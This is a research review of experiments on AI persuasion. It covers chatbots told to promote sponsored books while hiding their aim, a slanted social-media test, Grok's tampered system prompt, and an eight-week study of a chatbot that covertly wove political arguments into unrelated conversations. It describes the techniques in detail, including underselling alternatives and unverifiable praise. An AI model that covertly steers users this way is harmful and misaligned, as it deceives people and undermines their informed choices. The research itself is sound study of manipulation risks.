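The writing experiments asked people whether an assistant had influenced them, but didn't compare their answers with a measure of that influence. Glickman and Sharot (2024) made that comparison in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using a task with correct answers. They showed 120 people clouds of moving dots and asked what percentage were moving to the right. After each estimate, people saw an algorithm's answer. One algorithm was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made large random errors.

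After working with the biased algorithm, people began to guess too high themselves. Their average error in that direction rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they weren't copying it. The accurate algorithm made people more accurate, reducing the average size of their errors from 15.0 points to 13.5. The two algorithms had equal influence by two measures, but people said the accurate one had influenced them more.

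This is a clearer case of people underestimating a biased system than anything in the writing experiments, with some reservations. Whether a rise in bias equals a fall in error depends on how the researchers converted the two to a common scale. People may also have taken "influence" to mean help. And they were right to think that they had mostly resisted the algorithm, since it was off by 25 points and moved them by only two. Judgments about dots also differ from opinions on the death penalty or fracking because they can be checked against a correct answer.

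### Ordinary writing tools

The assistants in the writing experiments favored one side because researchers instructed them to. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to see how much influence was possible, so the results are a poor guide to what writing tools do by default.

Studies of ordinary AI writing help find that it changes what people express, but not in one consistent direction. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI found the writers more opinionated when they had used it. The writers objected to many such distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text. By contrast, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that heavy use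 led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. The same tool could make some people sound surer and lead others to avoid taking a side. These findings are about how the texts read, and the writers' own opinions may not have changed to match.

All the assistants also ran on models that are now old, and many people today ask a chatbot for a whole draft instead of accepting a sentence at a time. Someone who asks for a draft gives the model even more control over the frame, but does less of the writing. If people persuade themselves by writing, a full draft could change their opinions less than sentence-by-sentence suggestions do.

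The participants had little at stake. In the 2023 experiment they earned $1.50 for about six minutes of work, and nobody they knew would read the result. A person writing to an employer or a newspaper under their own name might be choosier about which suggestions they accept. They might also feel more committed to what they wrote, because it would be public.

We also don't know how long the shifts last. The experiments measured opinions soon after the writing task, and the chatbot effects that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up had mostly worn off within five to ten months. But someone who uses autocomplete every day would see the same slant again before the last effect had faded, and none of these experiments had people write a second essay.

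## Shopping assistants that favour sponsored products

A shopping assistant can influence what people buy because it chooses which products to show and how to describe them, so sellers have a reason to pay for favourable framing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University told chatbots to promote randomly selected books. About three in five people chose a promoted book, compared with about one in four when a chatbot only listed those books first. The chatbots in this experiment slanted their answers. ChatGPT now carries ads too, but OpenAI says they don't affect its answers.

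### Five ways to promote a book

The participants, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books, browsed a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles and each chose one, expecting to receive it. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books they saw as sponsored, although no publisher had paid. Sponsored books were therefore as good and as relevant as the others on average, and if promotion had no effect, people would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

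Each person used one of five versions of the shop, with about 400 people per version.

| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | Put them at the top of the results | 22.4% |
| Neutral chatbot | Showed them first, with the catalogue's own descriptions | 26.8% |
| Persuasive chatbot | Wrote descriptions that favoured them, and hid its aim | 61.2% |
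| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | Wrote descriptions that favoured them, and disclosed its aim | 55.5% |
| Subtle chatbot | Wrote descriptions that favoured them, while trying not to arouse suspicion | 40.7% |

The rate at which people chose sponsored products on the search page can't be distinguished from 20%, and replacing the page with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by a further 34 percentage points, or about 0.8 SD, which is larger than the effect of wording in the replicated disease problem.

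The chatbots ran on five models, which the researchers assigned at random: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B. In the persuasive version, the rate ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers found no significant differences between models after correcting for multiple comparisons. But each model had only about 80 users per version, so the experiment could easily have missed a gap of 15 points.

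The hidden instructions for the persuasive and subtle chatbots included a statement that participants had consented to being deceived. Some models might have been less likely to conceal their aim without that assurance, though a dishonest shop could include the same statement in its own instructions.

The stakes were also low. After choosing a book, people could keep it or swap it for $1. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet only 30% to 39% of people in each group kept theirs. Most people evidently didn't care much about the book they had picked, which probably made them easy to steer.

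People who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else, which the researchers take as a sign of "genuine conviction". We think indifference explains it at least as well. Someone looking at five suitable novels may not mind much which one they get, so being steered from one to another does them little harm. Steering could do more harm with a real sponsor, whose product might be worse or more expensive than its rivals.

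The researchers then revealed which books the shop had promoted and let people reconsider. About 150 users of the persuasive chatbot had kept their book. Of these, 26 switched to the dollar, and five people who had taken the dollar asked for the book instead.

### Two true descriptions

Suppose a shopper asks for a Second World War novel with a strong heroine. In this invented example, the assistant offers two:

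> *The Salt Road* is a novel with the strong heroine you wanted, a nurse who smuggles letters out of occupied Brest. Readers give it 4.2 out of 5, and the final chase lasts until the last page.
>
> *Winter Orchard* is a novel about a teacher who hides a radio in occupied Lyon. It is 410 pages long and starts slowly.

Both descriptions are accurate. But suppose the novels are both 410 pages long, have a rating of 4.2, start slowly and end with a chase, and the teacher is as brave as the nurse. The assistant could then have recommended *Winter Orchard* with equally accurate descriptions by swapping which facts it gave for each book. This is emphasis framing, and the shopper can't detect it from the descriptions alone.

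To find out how the real chatbots favoured sponsored books, the researchers listed 11 techniques. They had three newer models label the descriptions in all 1,207 conversations with persuasive chatbots, and counted a technique only when all three models agreed it was present. The labels matched those of two human coders well on a sample of 75 descriptions. The table shows how much more or less often the persuasive chatbot used each technique for sponsored books than for the others. The sample phrases come from the researchers' coding guide.

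| Technique | Sample phrase | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong praise | "must-read" | +96 |
| Link to the user's tastes | "right up your alley" | +65 |
| Claims about reception that the catalogue can't confirm | "readers report being deeply moved" | +43 |
| Popularity as a reason to read | "a beloved modern classic" | +33 |
| Caveats and warnings | "it's not for everyone" | −55 |
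| Flat, minimal description | "A collection of cosmic horror short stories" | −42 |

Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. Claims that contradicted the catalogue, such as an inflated rating, were only 3 points more common for sponsored books. Claims that nobody could check against the catalogue were much more common, so the experiment tested framing mixed with some embellishment. We can't tell from it how many people a strictly truthful assistant would have steered.

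People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The researchers conclude that the chatbots persuaded people more by playing down the alternatives than by praising the sponsored books. This is plausible, but the analysis can't establish it. Nearly every sponsored book got strong praise, so there were few conversations without it for comparison. The models also chose their own techniques, perhaps in response to what the user had said. When the researchers added measures of length and tone to the analysis, no single technique's effect remained statistically significant.

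The subtle chatbot used milder versions of the same approach. The difference for caveats shrank from 55 points to 38, and the difference for flat descriptions shrank from 42 to 8. This was partly because the chatbot had instructions to make all the descriptions similar in length, though it still wrote 29 more words about sponsored books. Its effect was half that of the persuasive chatbot, when both are measured against the 20% expected by chance.

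### Who could name the promoted books

After the task, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the shop had favoured. Their noticing score was the share of those books that were sponsored, so someone who picked four books, three of them sponsored, would score 75%. Anyone who said they had noticed no bias scored zero.

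The score expected from guessing on this measure depends on how many people say yes. A person who says yes and picks books at random will be right about 20% of the time, because a fifth of the books were sponsored. If 22.3% of a group say yes and all of them guess, the group's average score is 0.223 × 20%, or about 4.5%. The last column of the table gives this guessing score for each version.

| Version | Said they noticed bias | Accuracy of those who said yes | Noticing score | Score from guessing |
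|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Neutral chatbot | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% | 4.5% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% | 8.0% |
| Subtle chatbot | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% | 2.9% |

People get credit on this score only if they name the right books, whereas suspicion alone was enough on the general question that Fisher and colleagues asked about their budget chatbots.

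However, if everyone using the persuasive chatbot had said yes and guessed, the group would have scored 20%, more than the 17.9% it achieved. A low score therefore mostly reflects people saying no, so the first two columns are more informative than the combined score. They show that few people reported bias, but those who did usually knew which books the chatbot was promoting.

If we treat the neutral chatbot's 10.7% as a rough false-alarm rate, the persuasive chatbot's 22.3% gives a d′ of about 0.5. The d′ for the budget chatbots' users was about 1.1, so the shoppers seem to have been worse at telling a slanted assistant from a neutral one.

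The persuasive chatbot must have steered at least 19 in every 100 people without their reporting any bias. It raised the share choosing a sponsored book from an expected 20% to 61%, so it changed the choice of at least 41 people in every 100. Only 22 in 100 reported bias, and even if all 22 were among those 41, the other 19 reported none.

The researchers asked people whether the recommendations were biased, but not whether they thought the assistant was trying to persuade them or had affected their choice. Satisfaction ratings wouldn't have revealed the steering either, because people rated their experience 4.16 out of 5 with both the neutral and persuasive chatbots. They rated their experience with the search page 3.85.

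### What the "Sponsored" label did

One group was warned at the start that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. Their noticing score was 35.1%, about twice that of people who used the persuasive chatbot without the warning and labels. Most of the difference was because more people said they had noticed bias.

It is still strange that 60% of this group said they had noticed no bias. The researchers suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's advice. The word "bias" may also have confused people, who might not apply it to a chatbot that openly promotes certain books. Asking "Which books were sponsored?" would have shown how many people had seen the labels, which the 35.1% figure doesn't measure.

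The label's effect on choices is less clear. With the warning and labels, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, 5.7 percentage points fewer than without them. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1, so the difference could be due to chance. If that estimate is right, disclosure removed about 14% of the chatbot's effect, but the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a cut of about 31%. Warnings about political bias, covered in a later section, had effects within that range. An experiment would need about 1,200 people in each group, three times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 5.7 points.

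The comparison has two other weaknesses. The researchers tested the warning and the labels only together, so we can't tell what either does alone. They also ran this test in a separate study, which began about two weeks after the first one ended. The people who used the persuasive chatbot with disclosure were therefore recruited separately from those who used it without disclosure, although by the same method.

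Even so, more than half of the people who had both a warning and labels chose a sponsored book. One likely reason is that the chatbot promoted the books just as hard, and occasionally even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The labels also marked only the sponsored books, while much of the slant was in the descriptions of the others. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" above *The Salt Road* may discount the praise for it, but has no reason to suspect that the chatbot undersold *Winter Orchard*. A future experiment could test whether warning people specifically that the chatbot may undersell other books protects them better than a label.

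The researchers propose measures beyond labels, such as separating recommendation from promotion, having outsiders audit system prompts, or restricting the techniques shopping assistants may use.

### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026. More than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT ads by 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number was 20,000 in late August. OpenAI shows the ads to adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US (Fortune, 2026). More expensive plans have no ads.

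The ads appear in a separate box below ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, explains that the company's software selects them using the current conversation, the ad's text and the web page the ad links to. Advertisers can also describe the kinds of conversation where their product might be relevant. The software may also use the user's past chats if their settings allow it. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets the conversation to help choose the ad.

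When several ads are eligible, OpenAI holds an auction that considers both relevance and price. A standard auction of this type multiplies each bid by a relevance rating. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $4 per click with a relevance of 0.5, and a grocer bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9. Their scores are 2.0 and 2.7, so the grocer wins despite bidding less. It pays just enough per click to match the runner-up's score, 2.0 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.22.

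OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter" its responses. It also says that ChatGPT can't see an ad unless the user shares it and asks about it. If this is right, the Princeton experiment didn't test anything like ChatGPT's current advertising, because every version of its shop promoted sponsored books within the recommendations.

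The experiment's results on labels are also hard to apply to ChatGPT's ads. ChatGPT's label marks a box that contains only advertising, whereas the labels in the experiment marked one part of a slanted answer. OpenAI has also changed the label from "Sponsored" to "Ad", as Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* shows. *ChatGPT Ads* (2026) recorded the change in late June.

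Outsiders can check how ChatGPT displays ads more easily than whether ads influence its answers. The Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body, took screenshots in May 2026 and describes the ads as labelled and visually distinct from the answer. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the harder problem of how users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue. This concern is about incentives and isn't evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT that way. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. It also reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but users could trust a slanted answer too.

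An outside auditor could test OpenAI's claim of independence. People on the free plan can turn off ads in return for lower usage limits, so the auditor could ask the same shopping questions from free accounts with and without ads. If advertisers' products came up more often on the accounts with ads, that would be evidence against the claim. Equal rates would be reassuring but wouldn't rule out a slant towards advertisers in the underlying model, which would affect both kinds of account. To look for that, the auditor could track how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after it starts to advertise, and compare the change with that for similar companies that don't advertise.

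Fortune reported in January 2026 that Google had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. According to the online guide *LLM Ads Explained*, though, Google does show ads in the AI features of its search engine, Microsoft shows them in Copilot, and Perplexity has dropped them.

OpenAI is also testing a format closer to the persuasive chatbots. In September 2026, its *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an ad chat with an agent that the business sponsors. Choi (2026) reports in a Korean-language article for iNews24 that these chats are clearly labelled as advertising and kept separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversation. A user who opens one has chosen to talk to a seller's agent. The shoppers who saw warnings and labels also knew that their chatbot was promoting products, but they were relying on it to describe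 the competing products as well.

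## Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for a Baltimore Orioles player's statistics. Grok answered the question, then wrote about attacks on white farmers in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" for several hours that day. SpaceDaily reported that when a user asked why, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic.

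Chatbots can be wrong about their own instructions, but xAI's explanation was similar to Grok's. The company said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) that the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised more checks, round-the-clock monitoring and, according to IT-Online, public copies of Grok's system prompts.

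The EU's AI Act bans hidden influence of this kind only if an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts that accurate information can mislead and that a system can manipulate people without anyone intending it. But the guidelines exempt lawful persuasion, and the harms they discuss are mainly physical, psychological and financial. A slanted answer about a tax or a speed limit would therefore rarely break the ban, however well the operator hid the slant, while one that steered people into ruinous loans might. The ban has applied since February 2025, but its enforcement rules only since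 August 2026, and the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found little practical experience to judge it by.

People caught Grok quickly because its claims were unrelated to their questions. A more careful operator could tell a chatbot to argue only in conversations where the subject fits. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on people who used a chatbot for their own purposes, and found that the covert arguments barely changed their opinions.

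### A chatbot people could get used to

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless people switched to Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could provide a document describing their preferences, so that the new one would have some information about them from the start.

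Participants then had four weeks to get used to the service. They earned money for weekly tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and their average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of the active users into three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
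|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view when the subject fit | About autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Argued openly against the person's view |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |

The issue was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. Velez and colleagues chose it partly because few Americans have firm views on it and it has had supporters in both parties. It also comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or automation, and AI companies have some reason to promote it as a response to job losses their products might cause.

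In the covert group, the chatbot argued against each person's initial view on a basic income. For the few with no view, the researchers picked a side at random. The model had hidden instructions to watch for conversations that already touched on a related subject, then "weave in one or two sentences" making its case. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if an opening came up. A second model checked each attempt and removed closing paragraphs that sounded forced.

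### Four in ten never saw it

The researchers expected almost everyone in the covert group to see a mention of a basic income. After five weeks, only about a third had. The team then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested topics on money and the economy to its home page. All three groups got these additions, but only the covert group's chatbot had instructions to use them as openings to mention a basic income. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching 60% without the additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

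The chatbot mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, compared with 23% to 30% when the researchers tested the instructions on real opening messages just before the experiment. The rate was probably lower partly because people had written many of the test messages while doing paid tasks, which included researching economic data. Even a test on real messages can mislead if the people who wrote them weren't using the chatbot as they normally would.

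The rarity was also partly due to the chatbot. The researchers estimate that each person had about 18 conversations in which the subject might have come up, and the chatbot used only 11% of these opportunities. That estimate probably includes some weak opportunities. Still, the chatbot could have reached more people if it had been instructed to be less restrained, at the risk of sounding more like Grok.

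### One conversation against eight weeks

In the final survey, people answered three questions about a basic income, had the chat shown in the table above, and answered the same questions again. The first answers measured the covert effect, and the second measured the effect of the overt chat.

| Outcome | Covert, eight weeks | Overt, one chat |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on views | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
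| Same effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The overt chat moved opinion about ten times as far. The covert effect is so small that it is hard to be sure it exists. If the chatbot had no influence, a result at least this large in the predicted direction would still occur about one time in 40. The 95% interval runs from zero to 0.069 SD, and the 1-point change in support for monthly payments could easily be chance. Weekly surveys over the eight weeks detected no effect in any week and no sign of one building up.

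The covert chatbot was more persuasive when it argued for a basic income (0.057 SD) than against it (0.022 SD). When arguing against it, the chatbot raised the subject less often and tended to acknowledge the policy's benefits before casting doubt on it. The overt chat had the opposite pattern, moving supporters further than opponents, so supporters weren't simply more stubborn.

The tenfold gap somewhat overstates the overt chat's advantage because it compares a fresh effect with a partly faded one. People answered the questions minutes after the overt chat, while the covert group had often seen its last argument weeks earlier. People in the overt chat had also answered the same questions just before it, and a few may have changed their answers because they guessed that the researchers expected them to. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have shown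 how much of each effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the first covert effect was so small.

### Dividing by the people reached

The average of 0.034 SD across the whole covert group includes many people who never saw an argument. Comparing those who saw one with the rest of the group would not reliably show what the arguments did, because people who talk to a chatbot about wages and rent differ from people who ask it for recipes, and may have been changing their minds about a basic income anyway.

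Velez and colleagues used a standard method that avoids this comparison. Random assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who saw the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60% because some mentions didn't argue that side.) If the instruction could only affect people through those arguments, the whole average effect must have come from that 51%, so the effect on each of them must have been larger:

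effect on people reached = effect of assignment ÷ rise in exposure = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

In a group of 100, the total shift is 100 × 0.034 = 3.4, which divided among 51 people is 0.067 each. The published figure is 0.068 because the researchers divided the unrounded numbers.

The method assumes that nobody saw an argument only because they were *not* in the covert group, which is very plausible here. It also assumes that assignment could affect people's opinions only through the arguments they saw. This is a little less safe, since mentions that argued neither side might have had some effect, in which case 0.068 is slightly off. Dividing also doesn't make the evidence stronger, and the interval now runs from zero to 0.136 SD.

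The rarity of the asides can't fully explain their small effect. They reached 51% of the people. If they had worked as well on those people as the overt chat, whose effect was 0.36 SD, the average effect across the group would have been about 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36). The actual average was 0.034 SD, so the asides must have been about a fifth as strong as the overt chat on the people who saw them.

Their brevity is one obvious reason. In a typical conversation where the covert chatbot raised the subject, the sentences naming a basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People in the covert group who saw any argument saw it in 2.7 conversations on average, or roughly 150 words over eight weeks. That total is not far below 212, so the amount of text may matter less than how people encountered it. People in the overt chat were discussing the policy and could raise objections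 and get replies, while those in the covert group were trying to do something else. The most persuasive chats also contain many facts, and two sentences leave little room for them.

Fading probably explains some of the gap too. The next table groups people by how recently they had a conversation where the subject might have come up.

| Last possible opening before the final survey | People | Covert effect |
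|---|---|---|
| Same day | 289 | 0.122 SD |
| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 SD |
| Within 7 days | 1,834 | 0.059 SD |
| Everyone | 2,566 | 0.034 SD |

The effect is larger when the opening was more recent. In the 24-hour group, dividing the effect by exposure gives 0.14 SD for the people reached, about two-fifths of the overt effect. The researchers didn't assign people to these groups, and each row includes the people in the row above, so the pattern is only suggestive. It is consistent with each aside having a modest effect that mostly fades within days.

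Velez and colleagues also argue that more exposure to persuasion didn't change opinions more. They used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third then averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third's opinions moved no further. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further, and the experiment was too small to detect that.

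### What users noticed

In the final survey, people rated whether the service "felt biased" and whether it seemed to be trying to persuade them. They were not asked whether their own views had changed. The control group's ratings of the same service without the hidden instruction provide a baseline.

| Rating | Covert, eight weeks | Overt, one chat |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to persuade me | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
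| Felt biased | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

A rise of 0.13 SD here is about 0.13 points on the five-point scale. That could mean one person in eight moved up one step, or about one in 30 went from strongly disagreeing to strongly agreeing. Most people in the covert group evidently didn't notice anything, though 40% of them had nothing to notice.

The covert chatbot aroused much less suspicion than the overt one, but it was also much less persuasive. With either method, suspicion of an intent to persuade rose by about four units for each unit of opinion change (0.13 ÷ 0.034 for the covert chatbot and 1.55 ÷ 0.36 for the overt one). The covert ratio is very imprecise because the opinion change could be close to zero. Still, there is no sign that hiding the argument changed opinions more for the same amount of suspicion.

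People's trust in the service held steady, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. But they were less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend, both by 0.11 SD. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that would discourage a company from trying the same thing. Their measure of use is weak evidence about that, because everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, which gave dissatisfied users a reason to stay that customers of an ordinary chatbot wouldn't have. On the other hand, people who left this service lost only the payment, while someone with years of saved conversations in a commercial chatbot might put up with more.

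### When the user asks first

The covert chatbot had to bring up a subject that people hadn't asked about. Slanting an answer was easier for most of the systems in earlier sections, because people came to them with a question. Someone who asks a chatbot what happened in a strike, or which novel to buy, wants an answer and will probably read all of it. That answer can be slanted without adding sentences or leaving the subject, so users don't see the kind of off-topic content that exposed Grok.

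Velez and colleagues ran a side test close to this situation. In the third week, before the main experiment began, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, they instructed the model to argue that social media is good for mental health, not to volunteer any harms, and to steer web searches towards evidence of benefits. For the other half, the model gave both sides. The chatbot did not reveal its instructions to either group.

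The slanted version moved opinion by 0.168 SD in favour of social media while the instructions were still in place. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

Most of the change was in beliefs about harm. People who had used the slanted version were less likely to agree that heavy use harms young people's mental health, or that scientists think social media is harmful. Agreement with the second statement was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks later. Support for banning under-16s from social media hardly changed, so leaving out the harms seems to have affected what people thought the evidence was more than their views on policy.

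Velez and colleagues describe this test as a check on whether a hidden instruction could persuade people at all, and they group it with overt persuasion because they had told people what to discuss. But the chatbot never disclosed that it was taking a side, so in that respect its replies were more like a slanted answer to an ordinary question than an open argument. They moved opinion about five times as far as eight weeks of asides did. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the issues differed and the researchers measured the social media effect sooner. The researchers also preregistered the main test but not this one.

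A direct test would use the same service, again for eight weeks, but change the chatbot's instruction. Whenever people asked about jobs, taxes or money, the chatbot would answer accurately but choose facts that favoured one side, and it would never raise a subject itself. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the service, or about three per person over the eight weeks. That isn't many, but the slant could shape each whole answer instead of two sentences at the end.

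### How rarely people ask about politics

Slanted answers to political questions also depend on people asking them, and most conversations with chatbots are about something else. On the researchers' service, 0.7% of conversations concerned the 2026 midterm elections. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for Americans using Claude in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the vote:

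| Subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| A request for a voting recommendation | 0.01% |

These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who ever ask about elections is much larger. Someone who has ten conversations a week has more than 500 a year, so if 0.51% of them are about elections, that is two or three a year. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% planned to get political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. About half of American adults now use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. People ask more as a vote approaches, when a change of mind matters most, and they mostly want information rather than advice, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations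 with Claude*.

A few people do want advice and get it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to stop a Republican from reaching the final round of the mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. Nothing suggests that the answer was slanted, and it followed from her stated aim. But a slanted answer would have reached a voter about to act on it, which the eight weeks of asides about a basic income could not do.

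The effect on a whole electorate is roughly the share of voters who ask multiplied by the effect on each of them. If 15% asked and a slanted answer moved each one by 0.15 SD, close to what the default history summaries and the social media test produced, the average across all voters would be about 0.02 SD. That is even smaller than the covert effect in the main experiment. The average effect across users of a shopping assistant would not shrink this way, because they are all asking what to buy.

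### Laboratory effects and field effects

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracy, because researchers pay people to have persuasive conversations they might never have had otherwise. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Laboratory studies guarantee that participants receive the message, so they measure only whether participants accept it.

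Political campaigns have always had this problem. Political advertising realistically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to *Nature*'s commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the easy part, getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. Even the lower figure is far above the near-zero cost that a chatbot's running expenses alone might suggest.

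Unlike a campaign, a company that runs a popular chatbot already has people's attention and doesn't have to pay anyone to start a conversation. The covert experiment is the best evidence so far on what a company could do with that advantage. It shows fairly clearly that one method, adding short arguments to conversations about other things, is a weak way to change opinions, even on an issue chosen to make persuasion easy.

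Some features of the study probably made the covert effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. Few people had firm views on a basic income, so the same method should have a smaller effect on views about abortion or a presidential race. Participants earned money for chatting, and the researchers added opportunities for the chatbot to argue covertly when too few came up.

Other features of the study probably made the effect smaller. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and put them only in the system prompt, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Participants had used the chatbot for only about a month. They also knew that the study might show them persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. And the sample leaned towards people who follow politics, who are often harder to persuade. Of the participants, 62% had voted in 2022, compared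 with 48% of all registered voters in the three states.

It's hard to say which set of features matters more, but the biggest limit is that the study tested only one issue and one method. According to the paper, a company that tilted many answers to the left or right would give outside auditors more chances to catch it. That is true if somebody adds the slant after the model's release, but much less so if the model has had it from the start.

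Velez and colleagues point out that even a shift this small could matter in a close election, and a provider with tens of millions of users could produce it with a paragraph of hidden text. But their estimate for the ballot question ranges from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.7, so a company that tried this couldn't be confident of moving the result in the direction it wanted.

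## Warnings, lessons and tools that help people notice

An operator can slant a chatbot with a paragraph of hidden instructions, but a short warning may help protect users. In two experiments from 2026, a few sentences shown before a chat made people harder to persuade. However, all the participants talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their mind, and in one experiment it argued truthfully for what it judged to be the view of most economists. It is much less clear whether warnings help people tell a slanted answer from a fair one.

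### Four sentences about chatbots

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested a very short lesson on what language models can do. It made four points:

- Language models "can sound confident and persuasive, but their responses aren't always accurate or balanced".
- Besides making honest mistakes, they can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information".
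- People can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate.
- Their information may come "in a biased or selective way, emphasizing one side of an issue".

Participants gave their views, either read the lesson or read nothing, chatted with a model instructed to change those views, and then gave their views again. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing and zoning with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 Americans each discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with xAI's Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person started near the middle.

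One group in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue. For example, some people read that "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" with the claim that more emphasis on traditional family ties would solve many of the country's problems.

| Experiment | Warning | Effect on opinion change, in points out of 100 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | General lesson | −1.8 (−2.9 to −0.7) |
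| 15 issues | General lesson | −3.2 (−6.5 to 0.0) |
| 15 issues | Lesson plus the model's direction | −3.5 (−6.9 to −0.1) |

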